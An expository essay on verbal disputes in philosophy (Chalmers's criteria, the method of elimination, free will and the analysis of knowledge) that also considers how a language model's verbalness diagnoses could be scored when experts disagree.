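# Scoring judgments about whether a dispute is verbal when experts disagree

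## What a diagnosis of verbalness claims, and why it lacks an answer key

A verbal dispute arises because the parties differ over what a word means, not over the subject they are discussing. The standard example comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks quickly around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk always stays between them. James describes a group of people arguing over whether the man goes round the squirrel, and he tells them that the answer depends on what they mean by "going round". If they mean being north of the squirrel, then east, south, west and north again, the man does go round it. If they mean being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because he never gets behind it. Once they separate the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

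A substantive dispute, by contrast, would remain even if the parties agreed on the meaning of every word in it. Philosophers often accuse one another of mistaking a verbal dispute for a substantive one. A language model can also judge whether a dispute is wholly verbal, partly verbal or substantive, and say why. Such a judgment, with its reasons, is a verbalness diagnosis. These diagnoses are hard to score because philosophers who know a dispute well often diagnose it differently.

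### The narrow and the broad criterion

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), points out that no sentence is verbal or substantive on its own. If two people agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, their dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel" can be verbal. If two other people agree that he circled some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence is substantive. A diagnosis therefore applies to a sentence together with two parties and whatever they already agree on. A test item (one dispute as the model and the experts receive it) has to include something about the parties, because the question "Is Pluto a planet?" doesn't by itself give enough information to tell whether a dispute over it is verbal.

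One test is to replace the disputed sentence with the claim it is equivalent to under each party's definitions. If this yields two different claims and the parties agree about both, the dispute is plausibly verbal. Chalmers accepts this as a useful sign but not as a requirement, since many words have no clear definition. He cites Ishmael in *Moby-Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish while agreeing with the naturalist Linnaeus that it has lungs and warm blood. The two may agree on all the biology and differ only over the word "fish", even if neither has a definition of it.

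A second proposal, the narrow criterion, uses propositions, the claims that sentences express, instead of definitions. On this criterion, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal if and only if S expresses one proposition, p, for the first party and a different one, q, for the second, the first party asserts p while the second denies q, and both accept that p is true and q is false. James's own reading of the squirrel case fits this pattern. One side takes S to be about compass points, the other takes it to be about the squirrel's front and back, and everyone agrees on the facts about both.

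In Chalmers's deferential version of the squirrel case, both speakers intend "go round" to mean whatever their linguistic community means by it, and the community uses it in a single sense. One speaker therefore asserts the same proposition that the other denies, and one of them is wrong. Under the narrow criterion, the dispute is not verbal. But it is just as idle as the original dispute, and a good dictionary could settle it.

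Chalmers offers a broad criterion to cover such cases. A dispute over a sentence S is verbal if the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression T in S, and they are at odds over S "wholly in virtue of" that disagreement. The deferential squirrel dispute is verbal after all by this standard.

Ordinary mistakes about words have the same structure as this case. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, discusses an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American remarks that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a native German speaker, protests that there are far fewer, because he takes the English "billion" to match the German "Billion", which is 10¹² and not 10⁹. Guido intends to speak ordinary English, so his claim is false and contradicts the American's, but he has no mistaken belief about the world's population. A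 grader who relied on the narrow criterion would have to classify the dispute as substantive.

The broad criterion also has weak points, mostly in the phrase "in virtue of". Chalmers means an explanatory link that is stronger than causation. If a quarrel about a word made two people enemies, and their enmity then made them disagree about everything else, those further disagreements would not be verbal. Cohnitz doubts that a disagreement about meaning is always available to explain the dispute. Young children use words competently before they can form beliefs about words, so speakers may have no beliefs about meaning to disagree over. And on many theories the community fixes the content of a person's beliefs as well as the meaning of their words, so Guido and the American would have the same belief about what the sentence means. These objections damage Chalmers's account of why Guido's dispute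 is verbal, but not the verdict that it is. Cohnitz also counts the dispute as verbal, but locates the difference in how each speaker is disposed to apply the word. Chalmers has a fallback criterion that needs no beliefs about meaning, on which a dispute over S is verbal if the parties would, if reasonable, agree about S once they agreed on what T means. He admits counterexamples to that too, and treats his criterion as a way of pointing to a familiar phenomenon whose main mark is a distinctive pointlessness.

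A careful theorist can decline to take sides on how to treat deferring speakers. Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, represents a speaker by a set of beliefs and a plan for interpreting words. Suppose two people both plan to use "planet" however the International Astronomical Union uses it, but disagree about what the Union decided. Their disagreement is verbal if a verbal disagreement is one that disappears when the speakers interpret the word alike, but factual if it is one that disappears when they adopt the same plan, because they already have the same plan. Kocurek works out both versions formally, links them loosely to Chalmers's broad and narrow criteria, and doubts that any single account is the correct one.

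### Hirsch, Jenkins and Vermeulen

Hirsch (2005) gives a different account in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*. He begins with an acquaintance who maintained that a drinking glass is a kind of cup, then imagines a whole community that talks as she does and asks how a sensible interpreter would translate it. Under a principle of charity, the interpreter should, other things being equal, prefer readings that make people's shared assertions true or at least reasonable. In that community "cup" would plainly mean any vessel made for drinking from, so "a glass is a cup" would be true. For Hirsch, a dispute is verbal when each side, interpreted this way, speaks the truth in the language of its own imagined community.

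The test does not count every disagreement as verbal, because charity has limits. Hirsch describes a friend who claims that a ball thrown into the air comes down much faster than it went up. A community of such people would take the claim back after a few experiments, so an interpreter has no reason to invent a language in which it is true. Hirsch thinks most disputes are likewise not verbal, including those over God and extraterrestrial life. But he regards some disputes in metaphysics as verbal, such as whether any two objects together compose a third.

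Chalmers grants that the imagined communities handle deferring speakers well, but he thinks they fail for people who misapply their own words because they haven't reflected enough. Suppose Sue said something false that she believed. One person says that she did not lie. Another says that she did, because they think any false statement is a lie, but would withdraw the claim on reflection. Both have the same concept of lying, and a change of community would not alter what either expresses. The dispute therefore seems substantive by Hirsch's test, while Chalmers counts it as verbal.

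Carrie Jenkins defines a merely verbal dispute as a sincere and apparent dispute in which the parties do not disagree over the subject matter and only seem to because they use some portion of language differently. Miller (2022) quotes her definition in full in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*. Vermeulen's account, also in Miller's paper, relies on speaker's meaning, which is what a person intends to convey, as opposed to what the words themselves mean. When one party utters a sentence and the other rejects it, what the two mean must not conflict, neither may hold a belief that conflicts with what the other means, and each must wrongly suppose that the other is denying what they themselves meant.

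Miller tests these accounts on an argument in a pub. Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan corrects him, saying it was 69.8%. Aidan is thinking of the Alaskan primary and Evan of the Hawaiian one, and both figures are right. Miller regards this as a merely verbal dispute. He argues that Vermeulen's account cannot cover it, because the two are not asserting and denying the same sentence, and that Jenkins's account covers it only if "subject matter" is read loosely, with no stated limit. He proposes looking instead at the common ground, the set of propositions that everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes. One could reply that Aidan and Evan have merely failed to specify which election they mean, and that neither has misunderstood a word. An expert who held this view would reject the label "verbal" while accepting every fact about the conversation.

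### Wholly, partly and merely verbal

Chalmers's broad criterion describes wholly verbal disputes, which arise entirely from a disagreement about meaning. A partly verbal dispute also has a substantive source. Suppose Yahya says that a newly discovered body is a planet, meaning that it is round and orbits a star, and Nadia denies it, meaning that it has not cleared other objects out of its orbit. They agree that it is round and orbits a star, but Yahya thinks it has cleared its orbit and Nadia thinks it hasn't. Adopting Yahya's meaning would end the dispute, but if they adopted Nadia's, they would still need to investigate whether the body has cleared its orbit.

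"Merely verbal" is a more confusing label, because philosophers attach different conditions to it. Chalmers calls a verbal dispute merely verbal when nothing the parties care about depends on the use of the word. Kocurek reserves the phrase for disputes in which the parties misunderstand each other. If one person says that Bancroft went to the bank, meaning the place with the money, and another denies it, meaning the edge of the river, they are talking past each other. Kocurek contrasts this with an argument over whether a burrito is a sandwich. New York charges a sales tax of nearly 9% on sandwiches, and a state tax bulletin lists burritos among them. Two people can argue about this classification while each knows how the other uses the word. Kocurek calls their dispute wholly verbal but not merely verbal. A philosopher asked whether the burrito dispute is "merely verbal" might therefore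 answer no while believing that it is only about a word.

Arguments of this second type are called metalinguistic negotiations. The speakers use a word to argue for a view about how people ought to use it. The main source is Plunkett and Sundell's *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), which opens with a case from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary and the cannibals of a distant island all use "good" as a general term of praise, but they apply it to different people and actions. *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement* collects further examples from Plunkett and Sundell, including whether waterboarding is torture and whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Two people can agree about every step of a waterboarding session and still have good reason to argue over the word, since public attitudes, and sometimes the law, depend on what counts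 as torture. Chalmers accepts this. He holds that questions about what words ought to mean are substantive and, following the philosopher C. S. Peirce, calls them "the ethics of terminology".

Verbalness is also distinct from triviality in a more technical sense. In *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, Knoll (2021) discusses metaphysician Theodore Sider's proposal that a yes-or-no question is nonsubstantive if it contains a word with several equally good candidate meanings and the answer changes from one to another. "Is the pope a bachelor?" is nonsubstantive because the answer depends on whether a bachelor must be eligible for marriage, but "Was Kant a bachelor?" is not, because the answer is yes on either reading. Nonsubstantivity is a property of the question, whereas mere verbalness depends on how two particular speakers use the word. Knoll argues that neither entails the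 other. Experts who read the option "substantive" in Sider's sense will be answering a different question from the one on the form.

### The method of elimination

Given so many accounts, a procedure that does not depend on choosing among them would be valuable. Chalmers proposes one, the method of elimination, for a dispute over a sentence S that may be verbal with respect to a term T:

1. Ban the term T.
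2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties disagree nonverbally, and whose dispute is part of the dispute over S.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute over S is not wholly verbal, or at least a substantive dispute lies close by. If there is none, the dispute over S is wholly verbal, with one exception.

The residual disagreement is whatever the parties still dispute after the ban. If "murderer" is banned from the dispute over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer, the parties can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. That was part of their original disagreement, so the original dispute is not wholly verbal.

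In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" so that a planet must have cleared its orbital neighbourhood, which Pluto has not done. Suppose two sides dispute whether Pluto is a planet but can't use the word "planet". They can agree on Pluto's size, orbit and neighbours, so it is hard to find a remaining disagreement. They may still differ over whether astronomers should respect tradition, or whether scientific usefulness should settle the vocabulary of astronomy. But these differences bear on Pluto only through what "planet" ought to mean, so Chalmers excludes them and the dispute counts as verbal. Chalmers also uses it as an example of the ethics of terminology, so an expert could consistently call the dispute wholly verbal and say that a substantive question about usage lies behind it.

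Chalmers has a variant for questions of the form "What is X?" that he calls the subscript gambit. Some philosophers, for example, define physicalism as the thesis that everything depends on the properties of a completed physics, while others add that those properties must not be mental. The gambit is to ban the word "physicalism", call the two theses physicalism₁ and physicalism₂, and ask whether the parties disagree about either of them. If they disagree only about which thesis deserves the old name, the dispute was probably verbal.

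Most of the difficulty is in the method's second step. Chalmers offers a working test for whether a dispute over a new sentence is "part of" the dispute over the original sentence S: if the parties came to agree that the new sentence is true, they would (if reasonable) agree that S is true, and if they came to agree that it is false, they would agree that S is false. He concedes that this test can give the wrong result. Suppose Jo and Mo argue about whether a restaurant is good. Jo means that the food is tasty, and Mo means that the restaurant deserves a prize. Both think that the food is tasty and that the restaurant deserves no prize, so their dispute is wholly verbal. They also disagree about whether a famous chef still works there. Jo thinks she does, and would stop thinking the food is tasty if he learned that she had left. Mo thinks she has left, and would think the restaurant deserves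 a prize if he learned that she had stayed. If they settled the question about the chef either way, they would say the same thing about whether the restaurant is good. By the working test, the dispute about the chef is therefore part of the dispute about the restaurant, although it had nothing to do with how that dispute arose. Chalmers expects such cases to be uncommon and thinks they do little harm in practice, since the parties still end up discussing something real. They are a bigger problem for a grader who wants the method to give the right label.

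The exception in the third step is vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral term were "good", banning that word would leave people unable to state any moral disagreement, but it would not follow that their moral disputes were verbal. Chalmers thinks something similar happens in English. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist (who judges acts by their consequences) disagree about which acts are right. If "right" is banned, they will turn to "ought", and then to other moral words as each is banned. Once all of these are gone, they may agree on every nonmoral fact about an act and be unable to say what they disagree about. Chalmers still regards their dispute as substantive, because it has reached what he calls bedrock, a concept so basic that nobody can restate the dispute in more basic terms. He says the same about the dispute over whether mice are conscious. He adds that people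 can rarely defend a dispute this way, and that the defence is implausible for words such as "car" or "physicalism".

So if the parties have no disagreement left to state once the term is banned, that supports a verdict of "wholly verbal" for Pluto, but the dispute about mice may still be substantive. Telling the two cases apart requires a prior view about which concepts are basic, and philosophers do not share one. Chalmers notes that Daniel Dennett, for example, considers any question about consciousness empty if it remains after all the questions about function are answered. Cohnitz objects that appealing to bedrock concepts makes it too easy to count philosophical disputes as substantive, since they usually concern fundamental terms. He adapts Chalmers's example of a table holding two apples, where humans count two objects and Martians count three because they include the pair. Cohnitz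 argues that if the two species have different primitive concepts of existence, they are talking past each other, even though no change of vocabulary will reveal it. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement and denies that it is substantive.

The method is a heuristic that uses clear cases to help with unclear ones. In his lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers says it is not a reductive definition of a verbal dispute, a wholly mechanical procedure, or an exceptionless criterion. It cannot be a reductive definition because its second step already requires the user to recognise a nonverbal disagreement. A model that follows the method faithfully still has to judge whether each residual disagreement is itself verbal, whether it belongs to the original dispute, and whether the discussion has reached bedrock. Experts can disagree with the model on each of these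 judgments.

### Why there is no answer key

A model that diagnoses an item gives a verdict and some reasons. An ordinary benchmark scores only the verdict, by comparing it with a gold label, the single answer its makers treat as correct. This works well for arithmetic, where the label can be calculated. It also works acceptably when human annotators supply the label and nearly all of them agree, because the benchmark's makers can then attribute the occasional dissent to error.

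A divided panel of philosophers supplies no such label. Suppose nine of them diagnose the deferential squirrel case, five using the broad criterion and four the narrow one, and nobody makes a mistake. A majority vote would produce the label "wholly verbal". A model that applied the narrow criterion flawlessly would score zero on the item, and the label would show only which criterion was more popular on that panel. Chalmers sensibly replies to anyone who insists on the narrow criterion that there is no point in having a verbal dispute about "verbal dispute", but this is of little use to someone who has to choose one label. Philosophers may already have had such a dispute. Marsh argues in *Is the Hirsch–Sider Dispute Merely Verbal?* that Hirsch's disagreement with Sider over whether certain disputes in metaphysics are verbal is itself merely verbal by Hirsch's own standard.

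Naming a criterion in the instructions and describing the parties in detail would remove some of the disagreement, and any test should probably do both. Experts would still disagree over bedrock, where two of them can apply the same criterion to the same pair of speakers and reach different verdicts about mice.

No published benchmark appears to score models on verbalness diagnoses, so evidence about how to do it has to come from similar tasks on which annotators also disagree. Several methods could replace the gold label. A grader could compare the model's verdict with a soft label, which is the share of experts who chose each answer. A grader could also test whether the model can reproduce a particular expert's verdict, given the standard that expert applies. The model's reasons can be graded separately with a rubric, a written list of qualities with a meaning for each score. Some tests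 need no expert verdict, such as checking whether a model changes its diagnosis when the description of the parties changes in a relevant way and keeps it when only the wording changes.

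## Is the dispute over free will and determinism verbal?

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will if determinism were true, and incompatibilists hold that they could not. Among incompatibilists, libertarians think that people do have free will, and sceptics deny it. *On the Very Concept of Free Will* (May 2014) describes why people are drawn to both sides of the problem. If determinism is true, nobody seems able to do anything other than what they do, since nobody can change the past or the laws. If it is false, a diner's choice between soup and salad seems partly luck, because the diner's character and circumstances do not fully settle it.

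William James refused to treat free will as he had treated the squirrel dispute. He called compatibilism a "quagmire of evasion" and insisted that the problem concerned facts and not words. Other philosophers think that much of the dispute is about words after all. Their case rests on three claims:

1. Compatibilists and incompatibilists mean different things by "free will".
2. Once nobody may use the term, they agree on every relevant fact.
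3. Nothing further depends on which side keeps the term.

If all three claims hold, the dispute is both wholly and merely verbal in Chalmers's senses of those terms.

### Do the parties mean different things?

Balaguer, in *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, replaces the term "free will" with a separate name for each kind of freedom. Humean freedom is roughly the ability to choose and act according to one's desires. Frankfurtian freedom is the ability to control which of one's desires lead to action, through attitudes towards those desires. Libertarian freedom requires that prior events leave some of a person's decisions open, that the person still controls which option they choose, and that the openness contributes to this control.

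These definitions make most questions about compatibility easy to answer. Determinism could hold in a world where people's desires cause their actions, so it is compatible with Humean freedom. It is compatible with Frankfurtian freedom for a similar reason, and incompatible with libertarian freedom by definition. Balaguer concludes that the only controversial question left is which of these kinds of freedom is free will, and he regards this as a question about the analysis of a concept or the meaning of a term.

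One can reply that the two sides share a definition and disagree about what satisfies it. Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, cite a joint statement by John Martin Fischer, Robert Kane, Derk Pereboom and Manuel Vargas, who hold different positions on free will. The four write that much of the tradition treats free will as a power to make decisions for which one can be morally responsible. If both sides use the term this way, they mean the same thing by it, and Humean and libertarian freedom are competing theories of what that power is.

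But not every philosopher uses this definition. Morris points out in a separate essay that Thomas Hobbes and David Hume explained freedom as the ability to do what one wants without impediment, and that Frankfurt's best-known essay on the subject leaves out desert. The claim that philosophers mean different things by "free will" is therefore true of some pairs of philosophers and false of others. Caruso and Morris also urge philosophers to adopt their definition on the grounds that it keeps attention on the important questions, which is partly an argument about what "free will" ought to mean.

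May rejects the verbal diagnosis for different reasons. He thinks it uncharitable to suppose that philosophers have fallen into so simple a confusion. He also thinks we should assume a word has one meaning until there is evidence against this, and that the fact that positing a second meaning would make a philosophical problem go away is not evidence. On his account, "free will" expresses one concept with two strands: liberty, which is having at least two genuine options, and ensurance, which is the action's depending in an appropriate way on the agent's mental states and surroundings. Neither is strictly necessary. People readily apply the concept when both are present and withhold it when both are absent, but they are unsure when only one is present.

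To test this, May asked people to imagine a universe that starts again and again from the same conditions. In one run, a woman named Jill steals a necklace. Some participants read that she sometimes doesn't steal it when the universe restarts, which gives her liberty, while others read that she steals it every time. In some versions she deliberates and decides to steal, but in others she acts on a powerful urge that results from brainwashing, which removes ensurance. After excluding those who failed comprehension checks, May had responses from 226 people on whether Jill stole the necklace freely:

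| | Jill deliberates and decides | Brainwashing gives Jill the urge |
|---|---|---|
| She sometimes does not steal | 96% agreed | 39% agreed |
| She steals every time | 49% agreed | 30% agreed |

People might have taken "must happen" to mean that Jill's own thoughts made no difference, so May replaced "must" with "will" in a second experiment. The 228 responses showed a similar pattern.

May argues that these results count against ambiguity. If "freely" were ambiguous like "bank", most people should agree when either meaning is satisfied, just as someone who sits by a river or deposits a cheque has in some sense been to a bank. This is a reasonable argument against the view that everyone shares two meanings of "freely". His argument against separate dialects, in which different groups attach different meanings to the word, is weaker. He says that assigning people to stories at random should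 neutralise such differences, but random assignment only spreads the groups evenly across the stories. If half of the participants cared only about options and half only about control, about half would agree whenever Jill had just one of the two, which is not far from 39% and 49%. The 30% who agreed when she had neither are hard to explain on either theory.

May's results give some support to the view that the concept of free will has two strands, but they can't establish whether the dispute between a particular compatibilist and a particular incompatibilist is verbal. The experiments measure how members of the public judge Jill, whereas philosophers often say what they mean by "free will".

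### Do they agree on the facts once the term is gone?

In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson describes an "optimist" and a "pessimist" about determinism who agree on a great deal. The optimist thinks that blame and punishment would remain justified if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour in desirable ways. The optimist explains freedom as the absence of conditions such as compulsion, insanity and incapacity. The pessimist agrees that people have this freedom and that it is compatible with determinism. The pessimist can also accept the optimist's further claim that people often decide what to do, mean to do it and know what they are doing.

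If the exchange stopped there, the method of elimination would suggest a verbal dispute. But the pessimist goes on to ask why freedom in this sense justifies blame. The pessimist says usefulness is the wrong sort of justification, because people are justly blamed only if they really deserve it. So although the two agree about how people make decisions, they still disagree about what makes it right to condemn them.

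Caruso and Morris place this disagreement at the centre of the debate. They adopt Pereboom's notion of basic desert, on which a person who knowingly does wrong deserves blame just for having done it. The blame may also have good effects or conform to rules that people would accept, but neither is why the person deserves it. They define free will as the control over one's actions that this kind of responsibility requires.

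Caruso and Morris illustrate the point with two deterministic universes. In one, Maya deliberates and steals a car; in the other, Marina deliberates and decides not to. Both women satisfy the conditions that leading compatibilists set for acting freely. After their deaths, a judge who created neither of them can reward or punish them, but nothing the judge does will affect anyone's later behaviour, so deterrence and reform can't be reasons for punishment. Caruso and Morris think it would be unfair to treat the women differently, and they challenge compatibilists to explain how it could be fair. The example lets the two sides state their disagreement without the term "free will".

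Caruso and Morris do not address Balaguer, but their position amounts to a reply to him. He had considered the idea that moral responsibility makes the debate substantive, and he applied the same argument to responsibility. Suppose that Humean responsibility requires only Humean freedom, that libertarian responsibility requires libertarian freedom, and that people turn out to have only the Humean kind. He argues that someone who still wonders whether people are "morally responsible" is missing only knowledge of what moral responsibility is, not knowledge about people. Asking which kind of responsibility makes blame fair does not help, because each kind has its own corresponding kind of fairness.

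This last step is the hardest to accept. Two philosophers could give every kind of responsibility and fairness its own label and still disagree about whether the judge should make Maya suffer, which looks like a disagreement about how to treat her. Balaguer could answer that "should" has as many senses as "fair", but then he would have to say the same about a great many moral disputes. Anyone who follows Chalmers in treating basic moral concepts as bedrock will resist that answer.

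But the notion of desert needs the same scrutiny as free will. Morris reports that Michael McKenna, a prominent compatibilist, has "no clear sense" of what anyone in the debate means by it. Vargas says he is concerned with exactly the sense of responsibility that Pereboom describes, but Pereboom doubts that they have the same thing in mind. The remaining disagreement about desert may therefore also be partly verbal.

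### Does anything depend on the term?

Balaguer compares the debate to an imaginary one about astronomy. Carstairs and Caruthers study how scientists use the word "planet", and their theories differ on whether Wilma, an object beyond Pluto, is a planet. Astronomers who already know Wilma's size, composition and orbit would learn nothing more about the solar system from the answer, because the two scholars are doing semantics. He argues that someone who knew which kinds of freedom people have would likewise learn nothing more about human decision-making by finding out which kind deserves the name "free will".

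He thinks this holds even if the correct definition depends on more than ordinary usage. For example, if "free will" should refer to a kind of freedom that people actually have, one would first have to discover which kinds they have, and the definition would not help with that. People might even turn out to have libertarian freedom while compatibilism is also true, if the ordinary term names a less demanding kind.

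Balaguer claims only that the compatibilism question is nearly irrelevant to the nature of human decisions. He says it may still be worth caring about for reasons that are not purely theoretical. One such reason is the criminal law. Morris notes that the US Supreme Court has called free will a "universal and persistent" foundation of the legal system. If courts and voters think "free will" justifies retribution, philosophers who apply the term to a weaker ability may lend support to punishments they would reject.

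The claim that nothing further is at stake is therefore false for many disputants. That alone does not make their dispute substantive, since people can also have good practical reasons to argue about a word. But a dispute about whether retribution is ever justified is not just about a word, because it would continue after both sides had agreed on how to use "free will".

### Chalmers's pairs

Chalmers thinks that the compatibilism dispute as a whole is neither verbal nor substantive, because the answer depends on which compatibilist and incompatibilist are arguing. If they stop using the term "free will", one pair may still disagree about whether determinism rules out moral responsibility. Another pair may agree that determinism allows some degree of responsibility, but not the higher degree that would justify retribution. If they differ only over which degree "free will" requires, their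 dispute is probably verbal. In a footnote, Chalmers names philosophers to whom such diagnoses "might apply", and their writings show why he was right to be cautious.

#### P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson

Chalmers says that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen may disagree substantively about moral responsibility. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) argues that what people do for reasons depends on how they are mentally, so to be truly responsible for their actions they must be truly responsible for how they are. That requires them to have chosen to be that way. They would have made that choice in light of preferences they already had, which they would also have had to choose, and so on without end. Random events can't make them responsible, since nobody is responsible for random events either. He concludes that true moral responsibility is impossible.

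P. F. Strawson starts from resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which he regards as natural human reactions to the good or ill will of others. He hopes that attending to these attitudes will supply what the optimist's appeal to usefulness left out, without having to show that determinism is false. If he and his son could not use the term "free will", they would apparently still disagree about whether people are ever morally responsible, so Chalmers's diagnosis is plausible.

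Galen Strawson and P. F. Strawson disagree mainly over whether responsibility is possible at all, not over whether determinism excludes it, because Galen Strawson's argument applies whether or not determinism is true. They may also have different kinds of responsibility in mind. Galen Strawson means a kind that would at least make sense of eternal torment in hell as a just punishment. Morris argues that an account of responsibility based only on attitudes such as resentment, with no link to reward or punishment, would bypass the real issue between compatibilists and incompatibilists. But he notes that P. F. Strawson connected these attitudes with a readiness to accept the offender's suffering. An expert who doubted that connection could reasonably call the dispute partly verbal.

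#### Smart and Pereboom

Chalmers gives J. J. C. Smart and Pereboom as an example of a possibly verbal dispute, in which the two sides agree about responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom distinguish the backward-looking aspect of holding people responsible, which is desert, from the forward-looking aspect, which concerns aims such as protecting others and improving the offender's conduct. Pereboom denies that people have basic desert but accepts forward-looking responsibility. If Smart defends only the forward-looking kind, he and Pereboom agree about when and why to blame people, and differ over whether to call those people "free".

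Daniel Dennett has nearly conceded that he is in this position. Morris quotes Dennett's remark that a sceptic who shared his moral outlook would hold a view "only terminologically different from compatibilism". Morris concludes from such cases that the dispute is verbal whenever the compatibilist uses "moral responsibility" in a sense that does not involve basic desert.

#### Fischer and van Inwagen

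Chalmers says the possibility of doing otherwise is more central for Fischer and Peter van Inwagen. Van Inwagen is known for the consequence argument, which Balaguer sets out in *A dialogue on Free Will* as follows. Let P₀ be a complete description of the world before there were any humans, let L be the laws of nature, and let P be a complete description of the world when a man named Jay orders chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla. Let N(X) mean that X is true and nobody has ever had any choice about it.

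1. N(P₀ and L).
2. If N(P₀ and L), and determinism is true, so that P₀ and L entail P, then N(P).
3. Therefore, if determinism is true, N(P).

The argument is valid, but Balaguer thinks whether its premises are true depends on what "has a choice about" means. Many compatibilists would say Jay has a choice about P if he would have made P false had he chosen to. On this reading, nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws. But Jay does have a choice about P, because he would have got vanilla if he had chosen it, so the second premise is false. On an incompatibilist reading, both premises are true. Balaguer concludes that the dispute is about how to interpret words such as "choice", "can" and "able".

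Chalmers says that philosophers such as Fischer and van Inwagen may treat what an agent could have done as a bedrock concept, in which case their dispute could still be substantive.

However, Balaguer reports that Fischer thinks determinism is compatible with moral responsibility because of an argument that he does not think extends to free will. The argument uses Frankfurt's cases, in which a person chooses to do something but a hidden mechanism would have made them do it anyway if they had wavered. Such a person seems responsible despite being unable to do otherwise. The clearest disagreement between Fischer and an incompatibilist may therefore be about whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, rather than about the ability itself. A grader who turned Chalmers's footnote directly into an answer key would miss this possibility.

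### A bare item and a specified item

Suppose that experts receive this bare item:

> Philosophers disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism. Is their dispute wholly verbal, partly verbal or substantive?

Chalmers would have to ask which philosophers the question refers to. Balaguer would probably say the dispute is about meaning, and he also thinks the ordinary concept of free will is too imprecise for compatibilism to be determinately true or false. May also thinks the concept leaves some cases unsettled, but he denies that philosophers are talking past one another. Caruso and Morris would say there is a substantive dispute about desert. These experts could all read the same literature correctly and still give different answers.

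A specified item names the parties and says what they agree on:

> Lena and Tomas are discussing people in a deterministic world. They agree that these people deliberate, respond to reasons and act on their own desires. They agree about what these people could have done, in every sense of "could" that either of them can distinguish. They also agree that punishment there can protect others, but that nobody deserves to suffer just for doing wrong. Lena says these people have free will, meaning they can act on their reasons without compulsion. Tomas says they do not, meaning they lack the control that basic desert requires. Is this dispute wholly verbal, partly verbal or substantive?

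Nobody appears to have given both versions to a panel, but the experts' published views support a prediction:

| Expert | Bare item | Specified item |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Depends on the parties | Wholly verbal |
| Balaguer | Probably verbal | Wholly verbal |
| Caruso and Morris | Substantive at its core | Wholly verbal |
| May | Not verbal | Probably verbal, if he accepts the stated meanings |

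The added detail does not guarantee agreement. Suppose Lena thinks some wrongdoers in the deterministic world deserve to suffer for what they did, and Tomas denies it. Chalmers, Caruso and Morris would then have reason to call the dispute at least partly substantive. Balaguer might still say that Lena and Tomas are using different concepts of desert.

The specified item is also easier, because a model only has to compare the two definitions in the description of Lena and Tomas and check that no other disagreement remains. An item about Fischer and van Inwagen would be harder, since the model would have to work out what each of them believes. But a wrong answer could then come from misreading Fischer as easily as from a poor grasp of verbal disputes.

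## Is the dispute over the definition of knowledge verbal?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have argued for decades about what it takes to know something. Whether an expert judges their dispute to be verbal depends heavily on which criterion the expert applies. The dispute may seem more likely than the free will dispute to be about a word, since epistemologists are openly looking for a definition, but most of them think they are describing a single concept they all share.

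### Justified true belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) begins with the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. S is justified in believing P.

The third condition excludes lucky guesses. If William believes for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he had a true belief but did not have knowledge.

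Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, because Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is driving a rented car and no longer owns a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true. It is also justified, since Gettier assumes that a false belief can be justified and that its justification carries over to whatever is correctly deduced from it. Yet Smith's belief does not seem to be knowledge.

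Nearly all epistemologists accept that cases like this refute the analysis, but they disagree about what should replace it, and no proposal has won general acceptance. Some add the condition that the person did not infer the belief from a falsehood. Others replace justification with the requirement that a reliable process produced the belief. Ernest Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief, which is true because of the believer's skill, just as an apt shot hits the target because of the archer's skill.

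### Knowledge₁ and knowledge₂

Under Chalmers's subscript gambit, the two sides stop using the word "knowledge" and instead use knowledge₁ for justified true belief and knowledge₂ for apt belief. Smith has knowledge₁ that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, but he lacks knowledge₂, because his belief is true through luck and not skill. A defender of the justified-true-belief analysis could accept both statements. The two sides would then need something else to disagree about, such as which state is more valuable or which one a person needs before acting on a belief. Otherwise, they would be disputing only which state to call "knowledge".

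Chalmers applies the same reasoning to scepticism. In his example, a contextualist thinks that "know" refers in some conversations to knowledge-low, which people often have, and in others to knowledge-high, which nobody has. A sceptic thinks it always refers to knowledge-high, and a third philosopher thinks it always refers to knowledge-low. When asked whether George knows that he has hands, the sceptic says no, the third philosopher says yes, and the contextualist says it depends on the conversation. But all three may agree that George has knowledge-low and lacks knowledge-high. In that case they differ only over a word, unless they also disagree about the value of the two states or the part each should play in deciding what to believe. Evidence about how people use "know" can't settle those questions.

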